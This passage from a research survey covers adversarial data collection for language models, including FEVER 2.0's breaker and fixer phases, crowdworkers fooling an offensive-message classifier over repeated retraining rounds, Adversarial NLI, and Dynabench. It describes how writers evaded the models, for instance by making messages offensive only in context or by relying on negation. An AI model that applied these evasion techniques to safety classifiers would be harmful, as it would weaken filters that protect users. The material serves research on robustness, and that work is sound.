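The most successful attacks often used a false premise that did not affect the answer. In one, the writer stated that the first successful human organ transplant was a heart, then asked who performed the first successful heart transplant. Five of the six models did not correct the mistake, although a model can name the right surgeon without endorsing the premise. All six resisted when a writer called cash the least liquid asset and then asked why advisers recommend keeping emergency savings in cash. A sensible answer to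 that question almost has to contradict the premise.

A person answering the transplant question might also leave the mistake uncorrected, out of politeness or because it made no difference. Szelestey and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so their results can't show whether the models were brittle or were behaving much as people do. An uncorrected mistake about a medicine or a legal right could still mislead a user.

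## Later shared tasks, with checked labels and a repair phase

After the 2017 task, Ettinger and colleagues recommended that future organisers add a breaking phase to a task that already had participants and have outside judges check the labels. FEVER 2.0, a 2019 competition in checking claims against Wikipedia, did both and brought back the repair phase of the original security contest. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) report the results in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*.

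### How FEVER 2.0 worked

The competition reused the first FEVER task's dataset of 185,445 claims, which people wrote from Wikipedia sentences. A system must label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For the first two labels, it must also supply the sentences that prove the label. The FEVER score is the share of claims for which a system gives the right label and, where required, a complete set of evidence sentences.

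Builders packaged their systems so that the organisers could run them. This meant builders didn't have to produce a second round of predictions, which had been a burden in 2017. The organisers hosted eight systems: the four best from the first FEVER task, the original baseline and three new entries. Twice a day, breakers could send 50 trial claims to all eight and see the scores.

Each breaker then submitted up to 1,000 new claims, divided equally among the three labels. The organisers checked every claim and accepted it if it was grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's guidelines. They gave half of the claims to the "fixers", who tried to repair the systems, and kept the other half as a blind test.

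### Potency and resilience

A breaker's score is called potency. For breaker a, it is

potency(a) = c_a · (1/N) Σ (1 − f_sa)

where c_a is the share of the breaker's claims that the organisers accepted, N is the number of systems, and f_sa is the FEVER score of system s on those claims. The sum runs over the systems. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, which introduced the measure, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) count errors only on accepted claims. Potency is therefore the share of all submitted claims that were correct and also defeated a system, averaged over the systems. For a single system, this is the verified error rate, the share of written examples that the model gets wrong and whose label other people confirm.

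TMLab, a team from Samsung's research institute in Poland, won. The organisers accepted 84.81% of its claims, and its potency was 66.83%, so the average system error was 66.83 / 84.81, or about 79%. Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019) give the same figure in *TMLab*, their paper on the entry. The other error rates in the table are calculated the same way.

| Breaker | Claims accepted | Average system error | Potency |
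|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 84.81% | 78.8% | 66.83% |
| CUNLP (Columbia University) | 81.44% | 68.5% | 55.79% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 64.71% | 79.6% | 51.54% |
| Organisers' rewriting rules | 82.33% | 60.3% | 49.68% |
| Papelo (did not qualify) | 91.00% | 71.2% | 64.79% |

NbAuzDrLqg caused slightly more errors than TMLab but came third because the organisers rejected more than a third of its claims when they checked the labels. Some of the rejected claims were vague or hedged, which the guidelines did not allow. Papelo's potency was close to the winner's, but it had submitted only claims labelled "not enough information", so it failed the requirement to balance the labels.

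The eight systems already had an average error of 41.7% on the regular FEVER test set. TMLab's claims raised this by about 37 points and the organisers' rules by about 19.

### Attacks by people and by programs

The three qualifying entries combined human writing with some automation. TMLab submitted 155 claims, 104 of them generated by a modified version of the language model GPT-2. The program received sentences from two linked Wikipedia articles, along with some words to try to use, and produced claims that mixed facts from both. Two linguists independently labelled each generated claim, but they agreed on only 58.5% of them. Most of the claims were false and only 4.3% were supported by Wikipedia, so the team balanced the labels by writing supported claims by hand, using devices such as double negation, comparisons and calculations.

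*DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) describes the 1,000 claims that the Columbia team submitted. The team used rules to change dates, for example from "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", and a program to join pairs of claims about the same subject. People wrote claims that required comparing events, such as one that Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state". The team NbAuzDrLqg wrote most of its claims by hand but used templates for some. The organisers' own attack used 65 rewriting rules, 42 of which negated the claim.

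Thorne and colleagues report the systems' average FEVER score on each type of attack, counting only accepted claims. The table shows eight of the ten types.

| Attack | Produced by | Average FEVER score | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained comparisons of regions' sizes | Templates | 0.0% | 38 |
| Paraphrases using words from unrelated texts | People | 0.0% | 9 |
| Comparisons of events on different pages | People | 8.3% | 24 |
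| Rewritten dates | Rules | 27.5% | 94 |
| Replaced words | Program, with human filtering | 28.9% | 71 |
| Facts added from a second page | People | 31.5% | 130 |
| Facts mixed from two articles | Language model, with human labels | 38.1% | 44 |
| Two claims joined together | Program | 38.3% | 50 |

Hand-written attacks had a clear advantage in 2017, but the results here are more mixed. Templates defeated every system as completely as the human paraphrases did. The generated claims caused an average error of about 62%, well below the 79% for TMLab's whole entry, so the hand-written third of that entry probably caused a disproportionate share of the errors.

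The scores of zero also overstate how badly the systems judged these claims. On average, the systems labeled 43% of the paraphrases correctly but never found the right evidence. Scoring only the labels would have hidden this search failure.

### The change in ranking

A system's resilience is its average FEVER score over the breakers, weighted by the share of each breaker's claims that the organisers accepted:

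resilience(s) = Σ c_a · f_sa / Σ c_a

Here the sums run over the breakers, so a breaker whose claims were mostly faulty has less influence on the systems' scores. The number of claims per breaker makes no difference, and TMLab's 155 claims counted for slightly more than Columbia's 1,000.

| System | FEVER score | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 35.82% |
| CUNLP | 67.08% | 32.92% |
| UNC | 64.21% | 30.47% |
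| UCLMR | 62.52% | 35.83% |
| Athene | 61.58% | 25.35% |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 19.63% |
| Papelo | 57.36% | 37.31% |
| Baseline | 27.45% | 11.06% |

Papelo rose from seventh place to first, while DOMLIN, the best system on ordinary claims, fell to third. The blind test had 1,180 claims, so a score of 37% has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, which is about the size of Papelo's lead over UCLMR and DOMLIN.

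Papelo may also owe its position to often answering that there was not enough information, rather than to understanding the claims. It mostly gave this answer when Thorne and Vlachos tested it on claims rewritten by their rules before the competition. The answer needs no evidence and is correct for a third of a balanced set, so a program that always gave it would have a resilience of about 33%, higher than five of the eight systems. Papelo did badly on rewritten claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted. Its FEVER score on the more complex negations was 28.8%, compared with 66.4% on the claims before rewriting.

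A fact-checker that withholds judgement is less dangerous than one that confirms a falsehood. But resilience scores don't show whether a system withheld judgement because it recognised that evidence was missing or because it failed to find evidence that existed.

### The only repair

Columbia was the only team to submit a repaired system. The team added arithmetic rules for dates and a component for finding evidence spread over several pages. The system's resilience rose by 3.69 points to 36.61%, and its FEVER score on ordinary claims rose by 1.72 points to 68.80%, slightly above DOMLIN's.

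The Columbia team designed the repair around weaknesses that its own attacks had exposed, and those attacks were also part of the test. Columbia's claims carried about 26% of the weight in the resilience score, if the organisers' rules counted as a fourth breaker, as the published averages imply. A 14-point improvement on those claims alone would be enough to explain the whole gain. Thorne and colleagues do not report the gain for each breaker, so it is uncertain how well the repair worked against the other breakers' attacks.

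### Repeated repair of an offensive-language detector

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran all three phases themselves and recruited crowdworkers as breakers for *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, a study of programs that detect offensive messages. They defined a message as offensive if it would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the sender had just met online.

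They began with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points per session, with two tries at each so they could learn from a failed attempt. The points had no monetary value. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the classifier and began another round. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one.

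The average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The researchers then asked workers to continue a conversation instead of writing a single message, and the average rose to 2.89. Workers could now write something harmless by itself but offensive as a reply. The size of this rise is doubtful, because the paper also reports that 76.8% of messages in this round passed both classifiers, which would imply an average above 4 with two tries per point.

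For comparison, Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 offensive messages by standard data collection, with no model in the loop. About 18% of these contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial messages in each round. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the standard messages and 9.8% of those from the third adversarial round. In a blind comparison of 100 standard messages with 100 from the first round, the adversarial ones used more figurative language and more often required world knowledge.

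The table gives the F1 for detecting offensive messages, before retraining and after retraining on all three rounds of each kind of data.

| Test messages | Original classifier | Retrained on standard data | Retrained on adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Standard collection | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
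| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The zeros are by design because every adversarial message had to fool the original classifier. The score of 13.7 is more informative because workers never wrote against the classifier trained on standard data, yet it missed most of the third-round messages. Those messages therefore did not only exploit quirks of the models they targeted. However, all the classifiers shared the same architecture and the Wikipedia training data.

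The repair caused more false alarms on ordinary text. On Wikipedia comments, the share of flagged comments that were offensive fell from 85% to 71%, while the share of offensive comments that the classifier caught rose only from 82% to 86%.

The label check was also uneven. Two crowdworkers reviewed each safe message, but for offensive messages the label came from the writer. Dinan and colleagues state that these messages were clearly offensive but do not report agreement between judges. The safe messages also came from a separate collection of small talk, so a classifier could get part of its score by learning to tell the two sources apart.

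### The 2022 task on question answering

The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection held a shared task in 2022 on extractive question answering. According to the rules in the workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022), each team in the first track wrote 100 questions against a live model. The model did not change during this track, whereas dynamic data collection usually involves retraining between rounds. In a second track, teams submitted 10,000 training examples, and the organisers trained new models on them and tested those models on the questions from the first track. A third track was for better models.

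The team with the highest verified error rate won the first track. An expert checked that each question had one valid answer in the passage and did not require specialist knowledge. Teams could practise freely beforehand but could not withdraw a question after submitting it. Successful questions about the same passage had to have different answers, which stopped teams from rewording the same question.

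A team from the University of Texas at Austin came first with a model error rate of 62%. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, attribute the result to a systematic approach based on linguistics. The *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* describe the win as "pending validation", so the verified rate may have differed.

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe their experience as question writers. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. Before the expert's check, the platform counted 47 of their 100 questions as having fooled the model. They thought two of the 47 were their own mistakes, but that the platform had wrongly failed to count ten others.

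Most of the ten disputes arose from the automatic scoring. The platform accepted the model's answer if its word overlap with the writer's answer gave an F1 above 40%. One question asked what a film producer was working on. The writers' answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", and the model's was "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". All four of the model's words were in the correct answer, which has seven words, so the calculation was

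F1 = 2 × 1 × (4/7) / (1 + 4/7) ≈ 0.73

The platform therefore counted the wrong film as a correct answer. Writers could request a review by adding a note for the expert. The team also exploited the model's tendency to give short answers. For example, they asked for the "full location" of a story when the model would probably give only part of it.

Annotators working alone took about 26 minutes per success. Pairs took 46 minutes of combined working time, and groups of three took 73. The whole set took almost 30 hours. Practice seemed to help, as the solo success rate rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the fourth, though with so few questions the rise could partly be luck.

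Romero Diaz and colleagues were not satisfied with the questions they had written. Questions about names and dates rarely fooled the model, so they resorted to convoluted grammar. One question begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass", and few users would ask anything like it. The expert could confirm that a question had a correct answer, but the score did not discourage such wording. They recommended that platforms also rate how natural a question is.

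### Automated attacks in recent competitions

Some recent robustness competitions use programs instead of human breakers. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition in recognising machine-generated text, tested detectors against 11 scripted attacks. Participants received the attack code and could apply it to their own training data. This kind of test is easy to repeat, but builders can prepare for every attack in it, whereas a human breaker can respond to what a system does.

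Fact-checking researchers also tend to automate their attacks. Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, reviewed 38 attacks that alter or invent claims, and reported that attackers typically use rules or language models. Most of the studies use the FEVER datasets, and the field has no common set of models and measures for comparing attacks. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses a search algorithm to find changes that mislead a classifier.

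### What the scoring rules reward

| | Writer's score | Limit on repeating a trick | Label check | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 task | Break rate, weighted by system quality | None | None in the scoring | 2 outside building teams, 5 breaking teams |
| FEVER 2.0 | Potency | Balanced labels | Organisers, every claim | 3 new building teams, 4 breaking teams, 1 repair |
| Dialogue safety | Points without monetary value | Retraining after each round | Writer's judgement for offensive messages | Crowdworkers, 6,000 adversarial messages |
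| 2022 task | Verified error rate | Different answers within a passage | Expert | 3 teams presented |

None of the three competitions rewarded quantity. A breaker in FEVER 2.0 lowered its potency if it added claims weaker than its average, and TMLab won with less than a sixth of the permitted number. The 2022 organisers avoided this problem by fixing the number at 100, but teams could still skip any passage that looked difficult. A larger quota would have taken a long time to fill. At 26 minutes per successful question, 1,000 would take more than 400 hours.

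Teams had little more incentive to vary their examples. The rule about different answers did not stop a team from using one trick on many passages, and balanced labels did not stop TMLab or other teams from relying on one kind of reasoning. Retraining gave workers a stronger incentive in the dialogue study, because a trick stopped earning points once the classifier had learned to recognise it. When workers were writing single messages, the researchers also suggested a random topic half the time. The security contest had used repairs to identify duplicate defects, but this would rarely work for language systems, because retraining changes many answers at once.

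FEVER 2.0 and the 2022 task both rewarded correctness by counting a faulty example as a failed attack. The value of this reward depends on the guidelines for judging examples. The FEVER organisers rejected hedged claims that real fact-checkers might well encounter, while the 2022 rules allowed questions that hardly anyone would ask.

Recruitment remained difficult even after the organisers took over running the systems. The programme in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022) lists presentations by only three teams. It also includes a talk on better incentives for expert writers, among them a game called Fool Me Twice, in which players write claims that are hard to verify. Repair attracted the fewest volunteers. Dinan and colleagues completed three rounds of repair by doing the retraining themselves, whereas FEVER 2.0 depended on teams returning for another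 phase, and only one did.

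## Writing against a live model, round after round

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied the dialogue safety study's cycle of attack and retraining to natural language inference and collected about 169,000 examples over three rounds. This method is usually called dynamic adversarial data collection.

Nie and colleagues wanted to expose weaknesses in models that scored about 90% on SNLI and MNLI. They also wanted a lasting benchmark, one they could extend with another round if models caught up.

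### One round of Adversarial NLI

A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received a context, usually a passage of several sentences, and a target label. To make the labels easier to understand, the instructions described them as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. The worker wrote a hypothesis that fitted the target label, hoping that the model would choose a different label. The interface then showed the model's probability for each label. If the model chose the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later rounds.

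In one second-round example, the passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction, and the worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted entailment. The worker explained that the hypothesis was wrong because melee weapons are not good at a distance.

Two other workers checked the label. One chose contradiction and the other chose neutral, so a third worker broke the tie by choosing contradiction. The example now counted as a verified error. The result of this check determined where an example could go:

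| Outcome | Destination |
|---|---|
| The model chose the target label | Training set only, with no check |
| The model erred, and two verifiers confirmed the writer's label | Training, development or test set |
| The model seemed to err, but two verifiers agreed on another label | Training set only |
| The verifiers reached no agreement | Discarded |

Workers earned a bonus for each verified error, and their base pay rose as the rounds became harder. Without verification, a worker asked for a contradiction could have cheated by writing an obvious entailment and collecting the bonus when the model labelled it correctly.

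At the end of the round, Nie and colleagues added the new training examples to the existing data and trained the next model. Most of these examples were failed attacks. The published error rates imply about 16,000 verified errors over the three rounds, of which 6,400 went into the development and test sets. The rest made up only about 6% of the training set.

### Separate test writers and multiple models

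Crowdworkers have habits that a model can learn. If one worker often uses "only" to create contradictions, a model trained on hundreds of that worker's examples may guess the label from the word. Nie and colleagues therefore had some workers write only for the test set. The rest of the test set came from workers who could also contribute to the training data.

Before training on any Adversarial NLI data, RoBERTa scored 33.7% on the reserved workers' examples and 32.8% on the whole test set. After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% and 53.7%. BERT and XLNet, with the same training, also did worse on the reserved workers' examples, by 5.1 and 3.1 points. Nie and colleagues call these differences negligible. They are small, but the gap appeared only after training on the dataset, which suggests that the models had learned some of the workers' habits. The gap between reserved and other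 workers must be somewhat larger than these figures, because the whole test set includes the reserved workers' examples.

Workers can also learn a model's accidental weaknesses and exploit them repeatedly. They could do this in the first round, when they attacked a single BERT-Large model. For each later round, Nie and colleagues trained several RoBERTa models with different random seeds (the starting values for training) and picked one at random for each turn, so a trick that worked on only one of them would usually fail on the next attempt.

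Each example had to fool only the model that happened to be picked, but most exploited weaknesses that the models shared. RoBERTa models with the same training as the targets scored 19.3% on the second-round test set and 20.4% on the third, well below the 33% expected by chance. All these models had the same architecture and training data, so other kinds of model might not share the weaknesses.

### The three rounds in numbers

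| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Contexts | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development / test examples | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Error rate before verification | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Verified error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
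| Mean tries (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |
| Mean seconds per verified example (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) |

The verified error rate fell by more than half between the first two rounds, while the average number of tries nearly doubled. Much of this is probably because the target changed from BERT to a stronger model, RoBERTa, which had also trained on the first round's data and on an NLI version of FEVER. But the limit on tries also rose from five to ten, so workers could make more failed attempts on a difficult context. Each failed attempt counts as an example and therefore lowers the error rate.

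The small rise in the third round came from new text sources, and the models improved on Wikipedia passages. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, while the third added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, WikiHow instructions and texts from an older NLI dataset. On the third round's Wikipedia passages alone, the verified error rate was 6.92%, lower than in round 2, and workers needed 7.4 tries on average.

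Nie and colleagues point out that a lower error rate indicates a better model only if the writers are equally good and the contexts equally difficult. Even when only Wikipedia passages are compared, a change in the writers could have affected the error rate. They spent about as long per verified example on these passages in round 3 as in round 2, despite making more tries, so they may have become faster or less careful.

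### How wrong labels inflate the error rate

Suppose people write 1,000 examples for a two-label task and mislabel 5% of them. A model that is 90% accurate will err on 95 of the 950 correctly labelled examples. It will also answer 45 of the 50 mislabelled examples correctly, but these answers will count as errors. On the other five, its wrong answers match the wrong labels, so they count as correct.

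The model therefore seems to make 140 errors, and 45 of them, or 32%, are really label errors. If the model is 98% accurate, it makes 19 real errors on the correctly labelled examples and 49 false ones on the rest, so label errors account for 72% of the total. In general, if a is the model's accuracy and w is the share of wrong labels,

share of apparent errors due to labels = a·w / (a·w + (1 − a)(1 − w))

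If writers label 95% of examples correctly, and a model is 98% accurate on both correctly and wrongly labelled examples, its error rate without verification would appear to be 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. A test set made only of these apparent errors would consist mostly of wrongly labelled examples.

Adversarial NLI has three labels, so the formula does not apply exactly, but its results follow the same pattern. Examples that seemed to fool the model but failed verification made up 11.4% of everything written in round 1, 8.5% in round 2 and 8.9% in round 3. Verified errors fell much faster, so the unconfirmed share of apparent errors rose from 38% in round 1 to 51% in rounds 2 and 3. Without verification, about half of the apparent errors in the later rounds would have been unreliable. Some of the unconfirmed examples were probably ambiguous rather than mislabelled.

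Verification left few obvious problems. A linguist who examined 500 development examples from each round considered 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.68 and 0.72 in each round for the writers and first two verifiers. This is close to the 0.70 for SNLI and 0.68 for FEVER. However, the figures cover only the development and test sets, so they exclude examples that failed verification.

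Verifiers can also agree on a label that a logician would reject. A story from the third round says that Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing when he answered a survey. The hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The writer and both verifiers labelled it a contradiction, because people who say "some" usually mean "not all". The model answered "entailment", which is correct in logic because "all" entails "some". The example shows that the model departed from ordinary usage, but not that it reasoned badly.

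### Scores from 2019 to 2026

Nie and colleagues tested models trained on different combinations of data. The table gives each model's accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa | The same, plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
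| RoBERTa | The same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa | The same, plus all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| BERT | The same, plus all three rounds | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | The same, plus all three rounds | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, hypotheses only | The same, plus all three rounds | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

BERT's score of zero is by design, like the original classifier's zeros in the dialogue safety study. XLNet, which no worker had written against, beat RoBERTa on the two rounds written against RoBERTa, so the scores are not a neutral ranking of the models.

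Training on a round's own data raised RoBERTa's score on that round by about 25 points in round 2 and 24 in round 3. But a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses (last row of the table) trailed the full model by just 2.6 and 1.6 points on these rounds. Nie and colleagues conclude that the test sets were too difficult for the full model, not that the training data was poor. RoBERTa's score of about 86% on MNLI after training on Adversarial NLI alone, which they note, supports the quality of the training data. But a score of 44.4% on round 3 is weak evidence of inference when a model can reach 42.8% without the context. The context mattered much more in round 1, where it added 24 points.

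Current language models do considerably better on round 3, usually with a few worked examples in the prompt and no training on the dataset. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families on the round's development set. The largest was the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All six were base models, without the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They did poorly without examples in the prompt and much better with a few, but none exceeded 70% accuracy.

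Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the Adversarial NLI test had leaked into the pretraining data. Almost every example shared at least one sequence of eight tokens with that data, which is unsurprising because the contexts come from public texts. They found almost no sign that the overlap had raised scores in two models they trained themselves.

Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models with about 4 to 30 billion parameters on round 3. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so their figures are not strictly comparable with the accuracies above. Without worked examples, the models scored from 45.5 to 61.5. The best result was 66.84, for Gemma 3 27B with 24 examples in the prompt. That figure is somewhat inflated because it is the highest score from several prompts the researchers tried.

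Training can still help models of this size. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*, used reinforcement learning on Adversarial NLI and other data to train models that write out their reasoning before choosing a label. Their model with 32 billion parameters beat the best published results on 7 of 11 adversarial test sets. The count would rise to all 11 if the published scores of an earlier record-holding method were replaced with the much lower scores they got when they replicated it.

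The prompted models still score at least 30 points below perfect on round 3, but a perfect score is not a realistic target, because individual verifiers agreed with the writer's label 83.9% of the time in that round. Llama scored at most 70%, at least about 14 points below that agreement rate. A model can exceed the individual agreement rate by learning to predict the majority opinion better than one person does. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 92.9%, while individual agreement was 85.8%.

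None of these three studies tested the strongest systems of 2026, so it is uncertain how much room for improvement those systems have left. Developers rarely publish these scores themselves. Madaan and colleagues found that the GPT-3 paper was the only major release paper for a large language model to report results on an NLI benchmark.

### Dynabench

Nie and colleagues built their collection system for one task. In September 2020, Facebook AI, now Meta AI, announced Dynabench, a public platform based on the same idea. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) proposed judging models by how easily people could fool them, and argued that this measured quality better than a score on a fixed test set. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dynabench* that fixed benchmarks were quickly becoming too easy for models. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that its creators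 had thought beyond the methods of the time, lasted about a year before models overtook the human scores.

Dynabench runs in a web browser. A writer enters an example, sees the model's prediction and can ask which words influenced it most. Other people then check examples that seem to have fooled the model. The main measure is what Kiela and colleagues call the validated model error rate.

The platform began with four tasks.

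| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Extractive question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks, because the interfaces and target models differed. The NLI figure is also hard to reconcile with the 9.52% that Nie and colleagues report for their three rounds. It covers those rounds plus about 1,000 further examples. Even if every new example were a verified error, the rate would rise only to about 10%, so the two rates must have been calculated differently.

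The organisers adapted the method to each task. For the fourth NLI round, they combined two models with different architectures, which guards against the quirks of one model better than changing the random seed does. For sentiment analysis, they had workers either write a sentence from scratch or edit a real review, and editing produced more varied language. For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. After the first round, the analysts also made minimal pairs with the opposite label for about half of their entries.

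One objection to this kind of benchmark is that old weaknesses could return, because writers might concentrate on the newest model's weaknesses while the model forgets what it learned in earlier rounds. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on every past round and on good fixed test sets, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. Nie and colleagues saw no such forgetting in RoBERTa, whose score on round 1 rose from 68.7% to 73.8% as they added the later rounds, but they had kept the old examples in the training data.

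A changing benchmark also makes it hard to compare models from different years. Kiela and colleagues reply that researchers already accept this in annual translation competitions, where scores from different years are not comparable. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) offer a technical solution in *Dynaboard*. Developers upload the model itself to Dynabench, so the platform can run it on different datasets and measure its memory use, speed and robustness.

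Cost is another drawback. Writing and validating an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MNLI and close to $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, according to figures Kiela and colleagues obtained from the datasets' creators. The price per successful attack also tends to rise as models improve. Kiela and colleagues bet that adversarial datasets would stay useful for longer, and the scores on round 3 of Adversarial NLI give that bet some support. Several years later, large models still had not exceeded 70% on that round, while accuracy on some of the other NLI benchmarks that Madaan and colleagues tested had reached 80% to 90%.

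Facebook AI (2021) reported that by September 2021 Dynabench had gathered 400,000 raw examples and led to eight papers and four large datasets. New tasks included answering questions about images and translating languages with little available data. *Dynatask* (2022) describes software that lets people set up their own tasks on the platform.

Dynabench has since moved from Meta to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its benchmarks of computer hardware. At the time of the move, Dynabench had more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples, according to MLCommons. The consortium planned to use the platform for DataPerf, a competition to build better datasets and methods for selecting data. Its research group on data still uses Dynabench, according to MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, and lists dynamic adversarial data collection among its methods. But the group's stated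 purpose is now to benchmark datasets and the algorithms that work on them, which is much broader than finding sentences that fool a language model.

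## Whether training on adversarial data makes systems more robust

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench on the hypothesis that models would improve faster if people kept collecting data meant to fool them. In both Adversarial NLI and the dialogue safety study, retraining raised scores on new adversarial examples. These gains may only mean that the models learned what adversarial writers tend to do. A more robust system should also do better on difficult inputs from people who weren't trying to fool it, without getting worse on ordinary ones.

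Three studies from 2020 to 2022 compared training on adversarial data with training on standard data. Their results apply to the models of that time, mainly BERT, RoBERTa and similar transformers fine-tuned for a single task.

### Questions against weak and strong models

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write questions about SQuAD passages that a model trained on SQuAD would answer incorrectly. They used three models. BiDAF, an LSTM-based network, was the weakest, with an F1 of 77.5 on SQuAD, while BERT scored 90.3 and RoBERTa 93.6. Workers rewrote each question until the model's answer had an F1 of 40% or less against their own answer, and the researchers kept only the questions that met this threshold. They collected 12,000 questions for each model, or 36,000 in all, and used 10,000 from each set for training.

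Questions written against RoBERTa were also harder for people than those written against BiDAF. After the researchers removed test questions that none of three other workers could answer, people's F1 was 73.7 on the RoBERTa questions and 78.5 on the BiDAF questions.

Some questions defeated a model only because of chance in a single training run. Each original model had an exact-match score (the share of answers identical to the reference answer) of zero on its own test set, which contained only questions it had failed. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained the models on the same training data with different random seeds, BERT scored 18.9% on its own test set and RoBERTa 16.1%. Gains from adversarial training should therefore be measured from the retrained models' scores rather than from zero.

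The researchers then trained new copies of each model on 10,000 questions from one source at a time. As a control, they used 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions about the same passages. The table gives RoBERTa's F1. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Training questions | Test: SQuAD | Test: against BiDAF | Test: against BERT | Test: against RoBERTa | Test: Natural Questions |
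|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 |
| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 |
| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 |

Models trained on questions written against BiDAF had an F1 of 39.9 on questions written against RoBERTa, while models trained on questions written against RoBERTa had an F1 of 41.0. This difference is smaller than the standard deviations across training runs, which were 1.8 and 1.2. Adversarial data can therefore remain useful for training after the model it was written against has become obsolete.

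The questions written against BiDAF were also the better training data in most other respects. Training on them lowered RoBERTa's score on SQuAD by 2.8 points, compared with 10.7 points for the questions written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that as the target model gets stronger, the questions that defeat it look less like ordinary questions.

The drop in SQuAD scores disappeared when the researchers added adversarial questions to SQuAD's full training set of 87,599 questions instead of training on them alone. Adding the questions written against RoBERTa raised its SQuAD score from 86.3 to 86.5 and its score on the test questions written against it from 26.7 to 45.9. With all three adversarial sets added, RoBERTa scored 52.7 on those test questions and 86.9 on SQuAD.

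BiDAF, by contrast, did worse when trained only on questions written against it than when trained on ordinary questions. Its F1 on similar adversarial questions was 11.6 rather than 15.7, and its SQuAD score was 20.9 rather than 54.3. A model apparently needs a certain level of ability before training on questions it fails can help.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the good results on ordinary questions. Bartolo and colleagues tuned the models on validation questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions before testing on those datasets, which gave the models some help in adapting. Also, different people wrote the SQuAD questions, for an earlier project and under different instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of writing questions to fool a model from the effect of a change of writers.

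### Randomly assigned writers

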